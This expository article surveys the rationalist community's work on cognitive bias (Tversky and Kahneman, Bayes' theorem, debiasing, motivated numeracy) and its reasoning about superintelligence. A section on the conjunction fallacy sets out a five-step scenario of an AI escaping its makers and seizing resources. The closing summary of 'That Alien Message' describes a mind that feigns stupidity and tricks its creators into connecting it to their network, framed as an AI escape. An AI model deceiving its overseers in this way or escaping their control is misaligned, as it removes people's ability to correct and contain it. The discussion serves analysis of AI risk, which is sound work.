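# Reducing cognitive bias and reasoning about superintelligence in the rationalist and Singularitarian communities

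## The two aims and the communities that hold them

The rationalist community formed in the late 2000s around two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Its members try to find and correct cognitive biases, the systematic errors of human thought. Many of them also expect that people will one day build a superintelligence, a mind that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains, and they want to reason about such a mind without assuming that it would resemble a human being. This second interest is older than the blogs and comes from the Singularitarians, who expect superintelligence to arrive and work to make the outcome good.

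The two groups overlap heavily, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence (AI), is a central figure in both. But a person can study bias without having any view about future machines, and many people who look forward to superintelligence take no interest in the psychology of judgment.

### From the Singularitarians to LessWrong

The word "Singularitarian" dates from 1991, when the Extropian writer Mark Plus used it for anyone who believed in a Singularity, the point at which technology produces intelligence greater than human. The Extropians were a circle that hoped to extend human life and abilities through technology. In 2000, Yudkowsky's *The Singularitarian Principles* shifted the meaning from belief to activism by defining a Singularitarian as someone who regards the Singularity as a secular event, possible and beneficial, and works to bring it about. In 2005,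 the inventor Ray Kurzweil used the word more loosely, for someone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for his or her own life.

Also in 2000, Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. At first he wanted to hasten the Singularity. Within eight months he had begun to worry that a highly intelligent AI would not automatically be benevolent, and he turned from how to build a powerful AI to how to build a friendly one. In 2001 he published an argument against anthropomorphism, the habit of assuming without argument that a non-human mind has human motives, emotions or ways of thinking.

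According to its *About* page, Overcoming Bias began in November 2006 as a group blog on how to bring beliefs closer to reality despite natural biases such as overconfidence, wishful thinking, and the belief that one has already corrected for one's biases. A few dozen people contributed, but the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts. In February 2009 Yudkowsky moved to a new sister site, LessWrong, where readers could publish essays. His posts from 2006 to 2009, known as the Sequences, became the community's common reading. In 2012 members of the community set up the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, to run workshops on how to reduce such biases.

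The institute concerned with superintelligence is six years older than the blog concerned with bias, so for Yudkowsky, at least, the effort to correct human thinking developed alongside an existing worry about machines.

### What a cognitive bias is

Both blogs drew on still older psychology. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) proposed that people estimate probabilities with a few heuristics, or mental shortcuts. People judge how likely something is to belong to a category by how closely it resembles a typical member (representativeness). They judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind (availability). When they estimate a number, they start from an initial value and usually adjust it too little (anchoring).

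The shortcuts are useful most of the time. Tversky and Kahneman compare them with judging distance by how sharp an object looks. This rule has some validity because farther objects do look more blurred, but people overestimate distances in poor visibility and underestimate them in clear air. An observer who knows the rule can predict the direction of these errors.

One of their experiments shows the pattern in judgments of probability. Subjects read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from descriptions of 100 engineers and lawyers, and estimated the chance that each sketch described an engineer. One group was told that the 100 consisted of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other was told the reverse. Suppose a sketch is L times as likely to fit an engineer as a lawyer. The odds that it describes an engineer are then L × 70/30 for the first group and L × 30/70 for the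 second. Dividing the first by the second cancels L, so for every sketch the first group's odds should be (70/30)², or about 5.44, times the second group's. But the two groups gave essentially the same answers.

The most telling sketch was of "Dick", a married man of 30, able, motivated and well liked by his colleagues. The experimenters wrote it to convey nothing about his profession. With no sketch, subjects correctly put the chance that a person was an engineer at .7 in one group and .3 in the other. Given Dick's sketch, both groups answered .5, disregarding the good information they already had in favor of a worthless description.

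A cognitive bias is a systematic way in which human thinking departs from truth or from the thinker's own goals. Being systematic distinguishes it from bad luck and ignorance. In *Biases*, an introduction to the collected Sequences, Bensinger illustrates the difference with an urn of seventy white balls and thirty red ones. Someone who draws ten balls will often misjudge the proportions, but more draws will bring the estimate closer. If the white balls are heavier and sink to the bottom, the sample errs in one direction, and more draws may not help.

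### The standard behind the word "bias"

Calling a judgment biased presupposes some account of the right answer. We can check a judgment of an object's size with a ruler, but Tversky and Kahneman (1983) point out in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that probability has no such simple standard, because people with different knowledge may properly give the same event different probabilities. For most events, probability theory requires only that a person's judgments be consistent with one another.

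People fall short of even that modest standard. A combination of two things can never be more probable than either one alone. Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who as a student cared deeply about discrimination. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second, though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. To check whether subjects had taken "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist", the experimenters had new subjects rate the probability of each statement separately on a nine-point scale, and 82% still rated the combination higher. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the mistake on the rating version. Some psychologists still argue that subjects draw reasonable inferences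 from the way people ordinarily talk.

For revising a belief in the light of evidence, the standard is Bayes' theorem. With H for a hypothesis and E for the evidence, it reads:

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / [P(E|H) × P(H) + P(E|not H) × P(not H)]

Here P(H) is the prior probability, which one holds before seeing the evidence, and P(H|E) is the posterior probability, which one should hold afterwards. P(E|H) is the chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true.

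Yudkowsky's essay *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes's Theorem*, on the site Read the Sequences, teaches the theorem through a medical problem. One per cent of women aged forty who attend routine screening have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive for 80% of the women with cancer and for 9.6% of the women without it. The task is to find the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer. Of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of these test positive. Of the 9,900 without cancer, about 950 test positive. The chance is therefore 80 out of about 1,030, or about 7.8%. Bayes's theorem gives the same figure: 0.8 × 0.01 divided by (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.096 × 0.99).

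A positive result is about 8.3 times as likely for a woman with cancer as for a woman without it (80 divided by 9.6). This number, the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly a positive result should change the estimate. Multiplying the initial odds of 1 to 99 by this ratio gives odds of roughly 1 to 12. Although the test is fairly informative, the probability of cancer is still low after a positive result because the disease is rare in the group.

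The essay reports that most doctors answer between 70% and 80%, and only around 15% get it right. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) put the share of physicians near the right answer on the mammography problem lower, at 8%. The problem comes from an informal study of physicians that David Eddy published in 1982, according to *How to Improve the Diagnostic Inferences of Medical Experts*. The paper also describes an earlier study with a different test problem, in which 27 of 60 students and physicians answered 95% and only 11 gave the Bayesian answer of 2%.

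They also found that the share rose to 46% when physicians received the same information as frequencies, or counts of women. This is partly because the arithmetic is easier. Someone who hears that 80 women with cancer and 950 women without it test positive needs only to divide 80 by their sum, since the counts already reflect how rare the disease is. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) argued more broadly that nobody can judge whether the mind lacks a procedure for Bayesian inference without specifying the form of information that procedure would operate on. On this view, part of what looks like a defect of the mind comes from how the question is presented. The dispute bears on whether people who hope to cure bias should train the person or rewrite the problem. But more than half of the physicians still got the answer wrong in the easier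 format.

A good reasoner's probabilities must follow the rules of probability and also fit everything else the reasoner believes. In the 1974 paper, Tversky and Kahneman imagine a gambler who thinks tails becomes more likely after each run of heads. His probabilities for a series of tosses can be consistent with one another, but they are still unreasonable because he also believes that past tosses don't affect the next one. No simple formal procedure exists for checking whether someone's probabilities fit the rest of their beliefs.

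### Measuring bias and its correction

One can check how often a person is right. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of claims that prove true. Of the things a well-calibrated person calls 90% likely, about 90% happen. Researchers have tested calibration by asking people for a range that they are 98% sure contains an unknown quantity. In most of the studies that Tversky and Kahneman reviewed, the true value fell outside the range about 30% of the time, and scoring rules that rewarded good calibration did not remove the error. Everyday life rarely corrects it either, because few people group their past predictions by how sure they were and count how many came true.

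Debiasing is any training, technique or change of setting meant to reduce a cognitive bias. Examples include a statistics course and a laboratory form that reports test results as frequencies.

- Effect size (d) is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. If trained people score 60 on a test, untrained people score 55, and the standard deviation is 10, then d is 0.5.
- Retention means that a training effect is still present weeks or months later.
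- Transfer means that the effect appears in tasks and settings unlike those of the training.

Early research gives reason to doubt that training in reasoning transfers to harder problems. Tversky and Kahneman observed that researchers with extensive statistical training avoid elementary mistakes such as the gambler's fallacy, but make similar mistakes in more complicated problems when they judge by intuition.

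Knowing about a bias does little to correct it. Bensinger describes an experiment in which subjects predicted that a famous artist's name would sway their rating of a painting. It did, yet afterwards they claimed their ratings had been objective. People tend to see bias more readily in others than in themselves, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. This finding is awkward for a community organised around the study of bias, since its members may get better at spotting other people's errors but no better at spotting their own.

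### Why the same people took up both aims

In *From Skepticism to Technical Rationality* (2011), Luke Muehlhauser, who led the Singularity Institute in the early 2010s, called his understanding of rationality "the main reason I take the problems of machine superintelligence seriously". He thought sceptics' maxims, such as the demand for extraordinary evidence for extraordinary claims, were useful but vague. He wanted to replace them with what he called technical rationality: logic and probability theory as the laws for reaching true beliefs, decision theory as the law for reaching one's goals, and psychology as the study of how people break those laws.

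By the same reasoning, an untrained person's feeling about superintelligence, such as that it is absurd or sure to be kind, is weak evidence. The psychology gives this idea some support. All three heuristics work from familiar material, and nobody has experience of a superintelligence, so the closest comparisons are clever people and film robots. As Bensinger puts it, "Being biased and being unbiased feel the same," so people can't tell by feel when their intuition has become unreliable.

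Correcting for bias does not necessarily make superintelligence look more dangerous. Tversky and Kahneman noted that people may grossly underestimate a risk when its dangers are hard to imagine, but also that an expedition can seem far more dangerous than it is once someone has vividly described everything that could go wrong. The Linda problem suggests that a detailed story about how an AI takes over can feel more probable than the bare claim that something goes badly. But people also tend to underestimate the chance that a system with many essential parts will fail somewhere. Because some of these biases lead people to overestimate risk and others to underestimate it, a list of them cannot settle what to expect from superintelligence.

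Supporters and critics of the Singularity have accused each other of bias. The science journalist John Horgan wrote in 2008 that the Singularity was a religious vision rather than a scientific one and attributed its appeal to a yearning for transcendence, in effect accusing believers of wishful thinking. Kurzweil has replied to his critics that they intuitively assume technological progress is linear, while the data show exponential growth. Both biases are real human weaknesses, but finding out whether they explain either side's beliefs still requires looking at the evidence about machines.

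### Two meanings of "think as a superintelligence would"

The advice to think as a superintelligence would can mean predicting what such a mind would do, or holding one's own reasoning to the standard it would meet. These aims are easy to confuse, and succeeding at one does not make a person succeed at the other.

The mammography problem shows the gap between the two aims. A doctor who answers 7.8% has met the standard, because no mind could do better with those three numbers alone. A superintelligence would presumably notice further evidence about the patient and reach a different probability, even though the doctor made no mistake. To predict its behaviour, the doctor would also need to know its goals. Muehlhauser describes decision theory as concerning how to get what one wants, not what to want. A machine whose goal is to keep patients alive and a machine whose goal is to fill hospital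 beds would both calculate 7.8% from those numbers, but they would recommend different things.

The two aims also differ in how success can be tested. Experimenters can test a person's reasoning with problems whose answers they know. Forecasts about superintelligence cannot be checked directly because no agreed example of one exists, so the evidence has to come from substitutes, such as machines that outperform people at a single task.

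The two meanings overlap if a superintelligence would reason almost ideally, because the standard then also partly predicts how it would reason. For instance, it would not ignore the proportion of engineers in the room. This inference covers its beliefs but not its motives. People who guess its motives by asking what they would do with so much intelligence fall into what Bensinger lists as self-anchoring, which is using oneself as a model for others without thinking enough about the differences. They start from a human being and adjust, and people in anchoring experiments usually adjusted too little.

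## Overcoming Bias and the Sequences: essays meant to correct the reader's thinking

Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences to train people through reading alone. In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published hundreds of the posts as a book, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, with twenty-six sequences in six parts. The second part, *How to Actually Change Your Mind*, covers how people protect beliefs they already hold.

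Bensinger, who helped organise the book, thinks readers have to understand why good reasoning works and where the brain departs from it, not just read lists of biases. His evidence is a finding by Sebastian Serfas about the sunk cost fallacy, the habit of sticking with a bad investment because one has already paid for it. The number of accounting courses people had attended affected how prone they were to the fallacy, but their years of financial work did not. This is thin support for a book of essays, because it concerns a single bias and people who choose accounting courses may already have been better at such problems.

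### Four habits for the reader

One habit is to ask what you would expect to see if your belief were true and what you would expect to see if it were false, then look for something that would differ between the two cases. By Bayes' theorem, an observation that is equally likely either way is not evidence for or against the belief.

The case for this habit comes from an experiment that Yudkowsky (2008) describes in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told subjects that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a secret rule, and let them test other triplets until they felt sure what the rule was. Someone who guessed "numbers increasing by two" would typically try 8-10-12, hear that it fitted, and announce the guess. The rule was any three numbers in ascending order. Trying 1-2-3 would have exposed the mistake, because it breaks the guessed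 rule but fits the real one. Only 21% of subjects found the rule, and later repetitions usually gave about 20%. The experiment is good evidence that people make this error, but it does not show that learning about the error stops them from making it.

Another habit is to consider the opposite. Yudkowsky cites the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, who suggested that a person facing an unwelcome conclusion asks whether the evidence forces them to accept it, but with a welcome one asks only whether the evidence permits it. To correct for this, a reader imagines that a study had reached the opposite result and asks whether its methods would still look as good. Lord, Lepper and Preston tested this instruction in 1984 on people with strong views about the death penalty. Considering the opposite made them less one-sided, but being told to be fair did not. Of the four habits, this one has the most direct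 experimental support.

Yudkowsky borrows a rule from the psychologist Norman Maier that nobody in a group should suggest a solution until the group has discussed the problem as fully as it can. Another psychologist, Robyn Dawes, used the rule with groups he led, and observed that people are quickest to propose solutions when the problem is very hard. Yudkowsky also cites a small study in which Griffin and Tversky asked 24 colleagues how likely they were to choose each of two job offers. On average, they gave only a 66% chance to the job they thought they were more likely to choose, but 23 of the 24 took it. People apparently make up their minds earlier than they realise, which is a reason to delay proposing answers. Neither the study nor Dawes's experience shows that groups that wait find better answers.

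The last habit is to replace a disputed word with its meaning. In his 2008 post *Taboo Your Words*, Yudkowsky imagines two people arguing about whether a tree falling in an empty forest makes a sound. He asks them to continue without the word "sound". One then says that the tree produces vibrations in the air, and the other says that nobody hears them, so they have nothing left to dispute. The technique is based on Yudkowsky's judgment and a long philosophical tradition of clarifying terms, not on a trial. It also works only on disagreements about words, so people who disagree about whether a machine could outwit its makers will still disagree after they have defined "outwit".

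### Applying the psychology to global risks

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, brought this material to readers outside the blogs, although his draft of August 2006 predates Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky argues that people who estimate the chance of human extinction make the same mistakes as participants in laboratory experiments, because high stakes do not improve people's reasoning. He acknowledges that psychologists had not studied how people think about extinction, so he had to extrapolate from experiments on other topics.

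Yudkowsky starts with the availability heuristic. In a 1978 study by Lichtenstein and colleagues, people judged that accidents killed as many people as disease, though disease killed about sixteen times as many. A follow-up study found that such errors correlated strongly with selective coverage in two newspapers (.85 and .89). Memory can also make people complacent. Residents of flood plains often refuse heavily subsidised insurance, and they seem to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. Yudkowsky infers that people may underestimate the risk of extinction because nobody remembers an extinction.

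Films have given people vivid examples of one kind of extinction. Yudkowsky complains that journalists writing about AI bring up the *Terminator* films as though they were a historical precedent. He connects this with experiments on anchoring, in which subjects estimated the year Einstein arrived in the United States. Those who first considered 1215 or 1992 shifted their estimates as much as those who considered 1905 or 1939. Since an absurd date can move an estimate, a film that the viewer knows to be fiction might do so too.

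Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after learning how something turned out, that it was more predictable than it was. Kamin and Rachlinski asked people whether a city had been negligent in not hiring someone to watch a drawbridge, and defined negligence as ignoring a flood risk above 10%. Of those who knew only what the city had known, 24% thought precautions were necessary. Of those who also knew that a flood had followed, 57% called the city negligent. The experimenters told another group to avoid hindsight bias, and 56% still called the city negligent.

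Yudkowsky applies the idea of hindsight bias to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after a rubber seal stiffened in the cold. Engineers had seen warning signs. But to prevent the accident without hindsight, they would have had to address every warning that looked equally serious, which would have cost far more than fixing the seal alone. A person who forgets this will think that disasters are cheap to prevent and that the next one will be easy to foresee.

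Scope neglect means that people's concern barely grows with the size of a problem. Researchers asked three groups how much they would pay in extra tax to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. In another study, the stated risk from chlorinated water rose about 600-fold, from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per thousand people, but the amount people would pay rose only fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23.

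One explanation is that people picture a single dying bird and pay according to how it makes them feel. Others are that they pay for the satisfaction of having helped, or have a fixed sum in mind for the environment regardless of the question. In any of these cases, a catastrophe that threatens ten times as many lives will not attract ten times the effort. The studies measure what people would pay, not how probable they think a danger is, so they could explain why people neglect a risk they already accept as real, but not why people disbelieve in one.

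### The conjunction fallacy and a five-step prediction

The chapter's discussion of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake most subjects made about Linda the bank teller, bears most directly on predictions about superintelligence. Yudkowsky reports that Tversky and Kahneman also found the fallacy among professional forecasters at the Second International Congress on Forecasting. One group of analysts estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The second group gave significantly higher probabilities, although a suspension preceded by an invasion is only one kind of suspension.

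Each analyst saw only one version, so no individual contradicted himself. The mention of Poland may also have alerted the second group to a likely cause that the first had not considered, which would make their higher estimate reasonable. But in that case the first group's estimate was too low because they had overlooked an important cause. The experiment shows that even experts' forecasts depended on how much detail the question gave about how the event might happen.

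A betting experiment rules out most misunderstandings of the question. Tversky and Kahneman described a die with four green faces and two red ones and offered $25 to anyone whose chosen sequence appeared in twenty rolls. Of 125 students, 65% preferred green-red-green-red-red-red to red-green-red-red-red. The longer sequence contains the shorter one, so it can never win when the shorter one loses. The students preferred it because it has more green and so looks more like the die.

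Consider a prediction about AI with five steps. Engineers build a machine that does AI research as well as people do. It rapidly makes itself far more capable. Its goals differ from those its makers intended. They fail to stop it. It takes control of the resources on which people depend. If each step has an 80% chance of happening given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole sequence is

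0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

Each step is likely, but the whole story is about twice as likely to fail as to come true. A listener who judges it by how naturally each step follows from the last will probably think it much more likely than it is.

The condition "given that the earlier ones have happened" changes the estimates. A machine that has already made itself far more capable is harder to stop, so the fourth step is more likely after the second than it would be on its own. Someone who multiplies five probabilities estimated in isolation may get an answer that is much too low. The product also covers only this one scenario, and catastrophe could come about in other ways.

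The same arithmetic applies to arguments that people are safe. If safety depends on five safeguards all holding, and each has an 80% chance of holding given that the others have, the chance of safety is also 33%. Yudkowsky warns against arguments that a danger is negligible because of several facts, any one of which could turn out to be false. People tend to overestimate the chance that seven independent events of 90% probability will all happen, which is about 48%, and to underestimate the chance that at least one of seven independent events of 10% probability will happen, which is about 52%.

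### A list of biases as a weapon

A reader who has absorbed all this may use it only to find other people's errors, a danger Yudkowsky saw early. In *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*, first published in April 2007 and available on the site Read the Sequences, he recalls telling his mother that experts who are 99% confident are right only about 70% of the time. He then realised whom he was talking to and added that she should apply this to herself too. She replied that she would use it all the time.

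Another acquaintance learned about overconfidence, dismissed expert forecasts, and then made an elaborate forecast of his own. Yudkowsky warned him about people who use their intelligence to defend what they already believe. The next time they disagreed, the man accused Yudkowsky of doing this, without pointing to any flaw in what Yudkowsky had said. Yudkowsky calls this a "Fully General Counterargument", an objection that someone can raise against any claim.

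He supports these anecdotes with research by the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, who showed students arguments about gun control and affirmative action. Students with strong views rated arguments for their own side more highly, even when the experimenters encouraged them to be objective, and they spent more effort attacking arguments for the other side. After reading a balanced set of arguments, they held more extreme views. Those who knew the most about politics were more prone to these biases, which Taber and Lodge attributed to their knowing more counterarguments.

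A reader commenting on LessWrong's later rerun of the essay explained why the psychology of bias is especially easy to misuse. He could quickly think of several biases to accuse an opponent of, and bystanders would probably find the accusation persuasive even if it was false. He struggled to imagine misusing his knowledge of mathematics in the same way.

### Whether clever people are blinder to their own biases

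If the danger is real, people who are good at reasoning should sometimes be worse at judging themselves. In 2012 Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich looked for this effect in the bias blind spot. They asked people how prone they and others were to classic biases such as anchoring, and gave them problems that test for those biases. According to *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, they also collected self-reported scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, and results on the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose problems have tempting wrong answers. Two questionnaires measured how much people enjoyed thinking and how open-minded their thinking was.

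People with higher scores on these measures had larger blind spots. The size of a person's blind spot was generally unrelated to performance on the bias problems, so people who saw less bias in themselves were not generally less biased.

Some reports exaggerated this result. In the June 2012 LessWrong thread *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, opened by BlazeOrangeDeer, the commenter VincentYu objected to a Jonah Lehrer article headlined "Why smart people are stupid". West and his colleagues had found that intelligence does not shrink the blind spot, but did not find that it makes people more biased. They had written that most biases are less common, or at least no more common, among people of higher ability. Intelligence may well reduce a person's errors without helping them notice the ones that remain.

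Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, made a stronger claim. He thought that skilled reasoners use their skill selectively, to protect what their political group believes. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested this on 1,111 American adults with a problem that most people find hard. A fictional example from *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* shows the difficulty:

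| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share in which crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 | 84% |

In the table, crime rose in a smaller share of the cities with gun control than of those without it, so the data favour gun control. Many people conclude that gun control increases crime because they look only at the number of cities where crime rose. That number is more than twice as high for cities with gun control, but the table also includes more of them.

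Kahan and colleagues gave some subjects a table like this about a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and gave others the same numbers as results for a skin cream. They also varied which conclusion was correct by swapping the column headings. Each subject saw only one version. The researchers measured numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers, with a short test on which people answered 3.7 questions correctly on average.

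Overall, 59% of subjects misread the data. On the skin cream problem, 75% of the most numerate tenth got the right answer, and political views made no significant difference. On the gun problem, only 57% of that group got it right. Subjects of both parties did better when the correct answer suited their politics, by 45 percentage points among those with seven correct answers on the numeracy test and by 25 points among those with three. Kahan argues that a wrong belief about gun policy does an individual no harm, whereas disagreeing with friends may do a good deal. On his account, people therefore make the effort to calculate only when the obvious reading is unwelcome, and only the numerate succeed.

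If studying a list of biases affects people the way numeracy does, it could make them disagree more with their opponents. But the statistical support for this was weak from the start, because the difference between the two gaps was 20 points, plus or minus 16.

Later studies mostly failed to find the motivated numeracy effect. Ballarini and Sloman reported a failure in 2017, though the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2017), a guest post on Kahan's own site, questioned whether they had repeated the same experiment. Persson and colleagues, in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), fixed their method in advance and did not reproduce the effect either. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023), asked a large, nationally representative American sample about five disputed issues. People read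 a table more accurately when it suited their politics, but numerate people were more accurate whether or not it suited theirs.

*Interpreting politically-charged numerical information* describes the same pattern. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues tested 746 people in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*. Their result was closer to Kahan's, but they did not find greater polarization among the most numerate either. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* was inconclusive on whether numeracy changes how strongly people's attitudes influence their reasoning.

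The philosophical paper *Where is the motivation in motivated numeracy?* (2024) objects that, even if Kahan's effect exists, motivation in his account affects only when people start reasoning. Once they start, they may reason perfectly well. Their beliefs would still be one-sided, but the remedy would be to check welcome conclusions as often as unwelcome ones, and skill with numbers would help.

The evidence therefore supports a milder warning than Kahan's. Stanovich et al. (2013) found that the tendency to favour one's own side is barely related to intelligence. Intelligence thus offers little protection against this bias, but there is little reason to think it makes the bias worse. None of these studies tested people before and after they learned about biases, so Yudkowsky's fear about his readers remains a plausible guess based on a few acquaintances and research into political knowledge.

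### How the community answers the danger

Yudkowsky's remedy in the 2007 essay was never to mention overconfidence until he had explained how people attack arguments they dislike, and in one talk he spent half an hour on that explanation. He gives no evidence that the order matters, and his story about the acquaintance who turned the warning into an accusation suggests that the approach can fail. So does the drawbridge experiment, in which a direct warning about hindsight had almost no effect. LessWrong's wiki summary of the essay acknowledges this and adds that knowing about this danger can itself backfire.

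He also tried to stop people from treating an admission of bias as an achievement. In a post that Econlib excerpted in *From Eliezer at Overcoming Bias* (2007), he asked readers not to confess that they were as flawed as he was unless they could say what they planned to do about it. The demand is sensible, though a plan may not work. Practice with feedback has a better record than warnings. In an experiment by Alpert and Raiffa that Yudkowsky describes in his chapter, subjects gave ranges they were 98% sure contained the right answer, but the ranges missed it 34% of the time. After the experimenters scored them and explained calibration at length, their ranges missed on 19% of a new set of questions, still far above the correct 2%.

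Yudkowsky criticises himself in the chapter. He once gave a 90% chance that someone would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 the most likely year, and he came to regard that forecast as "complete gibberish". He also admits that he used to expect the greatest benefits from AI and feel no anxiety about it. He compares this with experiments in which people who heard about a technology's benefits lowered their estimate of its risks. These admissions are honest, but they concern opinions he had already abandoned, and finding a bias in something he still believed would be a harder test of even-handedness.

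His best answer is a rule about arguments rather than self-knowledge. Anyone who accuses an opponent of bias should first show that the opponent has the facts wrong, and if there is no factual error, the psychology doesn't matter. Some accusations are easier to connect to the facts than others. For example, to accuse someone of the conjunction fallacy, a critic has to name the details that make the story improbable, and the other person can then defend each one.

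Yudkowsky applies the rule to the journalist Joel Garreau, who seemed to find a gradual rise in machine intelligence a more mature idea than a sudden one. Yudkowsky answers that the speed of the rise is a technical question that psychology cannot settle. The rule also applies to his own side. Near the end of the chapter, he lists psychological reasons why so few people work to prevent human extinction, including overconfidence, the influence of films, and the habit of checking whether anyone else is alarmed. These may explain why people neglect a serious risk, but they cannot show that the risk is serious.

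## An ideal reasoner as the standard for human thought: the story "That Alien Message"

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message*, posted in May 2008, tries to convey how much better than humans a mind could reason, which a list of human biases does little to show. The story is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 on our scale and one person in a thousand has the potential of an Einstein. One night the stars begin to change, one each second, and each becomes either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer. The changes look evenly timed only from Earth, so something has apparently aimed them here. People record them as a string of ones and zeros and search it for patterns.

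Neighbouring groups of 32 bits nearly match, and the string roughly repeats after 16,384 bits, which suggests a grid 512 groups wide. The signal stops after about seven weeks and 4,194,304 bits, enough for 256 rows. After years of work, researchers are left with two theories. The grid is either a flat picture of objects in a five-dimensional space or an encoding of a cellular automaton, a pattern that develops cell by cell under simple rules. The researchers know that a complicated theory can fit old data and still be worthless, so they show bright students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' models predict the other 224.

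Ten years later a second grid arrives, and its first 128 bits disprove the automaton theories. Some of the five-dimensional objects have moved slightly, so physicists start to work out laws of motion. A third grid shows how the motion changes over time and forces a major correction. By the fifth grid, the pictures look almost exactly as the physicists expect.

Much later, the objects turn out to include the senders, tentacled creatures who are trying to teach humanity the word "rock". Humanity concludes that it lives in a simulation on the aliens' computer and that the aliens are not very bright. It pretends to be stupid too, persuades them to connect it to their internet, and tricks one of them into mixing chemicals that assemble into tiny machines. This takes humanity half a billion years, which is three days for the aliens. Humanity is in the position of an AI that escapes from its makers,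 so a reader who cheers for the human scientists has taken the AI's side.

### The claim about a falling apple

Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that even Einstein wasted nearly all the information in his observations. He claims that a Bayesian superintelligence, one that revises its beliefs by Bayes' theorem, could watch a falling apple through a webcam and be actively considering general relativity by the third frame. General relativity is Einstein's theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time. Yudkowsky adds that it would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics".

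It takes at least three frames to show acceleration, because two show only how far the apple has moved. An apple that falls one unit in the first interval falls three in the next and five in the one after, an increase of two each time. Three frames contain only one of these increases, so it takes a fourth to check that the increase stays the same. A summary from LessWrong's wiki, which *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message* reproduces, makes a more modest claim than Yudkowsky's. It compares the feat to the first human to see an apple fall realising at once that the distance grows with the square of the time.

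Yudkowsky wants readers to compare themselves with an ideal reasoner rather than with other people. Einstein looks exceptional next to other physicists, but by this standard he wasted only slightly less evidence than they did. The standard also counts it as a mistake for an ordinary reader to take longer than necessary to accept a conclusion. Someone who accepts one after years of evidence may feel careful, though the first month's evidence may have been enough. The story offers little help in recognizing sooner when the evidence is sufficient, apart from the researchers' habit of testing theories on data that the theorists have not seen.

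### Measuring evidence in bits

Judging whether someone was too slow or too quick requires a measure of evidence, and Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *How Much Evidence Does It Take?* uses bits. An observation supplies one bit of evidence for a hypothesis if it is twice as likely when the hypothesis is true as when it is false, and each bit doubles the odds of the hypothesis.

A hypothesis with a prior probability of 1 in 1,024 has odds of 1 to 1,023. Ten independent observations, each favouring it two to one, multiply those odds by 2^10, or 1,024.

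| Observations | Odds for the hypothesis | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,023 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 32 to 1,023 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1,023 | 50% |
| 17 | 131,072 to 1,023 | 99.2% |

The first ten bits only bring the hypothesis to even odds, and seven more make it nearly certain. Most of the evidence is therefore needed to single out the hypothesis from its many rivals. *Amount of evidence*, an Alignment Forum entry, makes the same point. This is why it would be an achievement for a machine just to have general relativity on a short list.

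People can also stop gathering evidence too early. Yudkowsky imagines a lottery with 131,115,985 possible tickets and a box that always beeps for the winning ticket but beeps for only a quarter of the losing ones. Each beep provides two bits of evidence. A ticket that makes ten such boxes beep seems to have overwhelming support, since a losing ticket would do so less than once in a million tries. But there are so many losing tickets that about 125 of them would also make all ten boxes beep.

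The observations in the table must also be independent. If ten newspapers copy one report, a reader has one bit of evidence, not ten, and the probability is still only about 0.2%. Satvik Beri, a data scientist whose comments appear in *Strong evidence is common*, warns that people become overconfident when they add up many small, connected pieces of information as if they were independent. He finds Bayes' theorem so hard to apply that he rarely uses it at work.

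### Solomonoff induction

Yudkowsky accepts that a given amount of data limits what anyone can learn from it, but he thinks the limit is far higher than people assume. On average, one more bit of data can eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. Suppose a share p of that probability belongs to hypotheses that predict a one, and the rest to hypotheses that predict a zero. A one arrives with probability p and eliminates 1 − p, while a zero arrives with probability 1 − p and eliminates p. The expected loss is 2p(1 − p), which is at most half.

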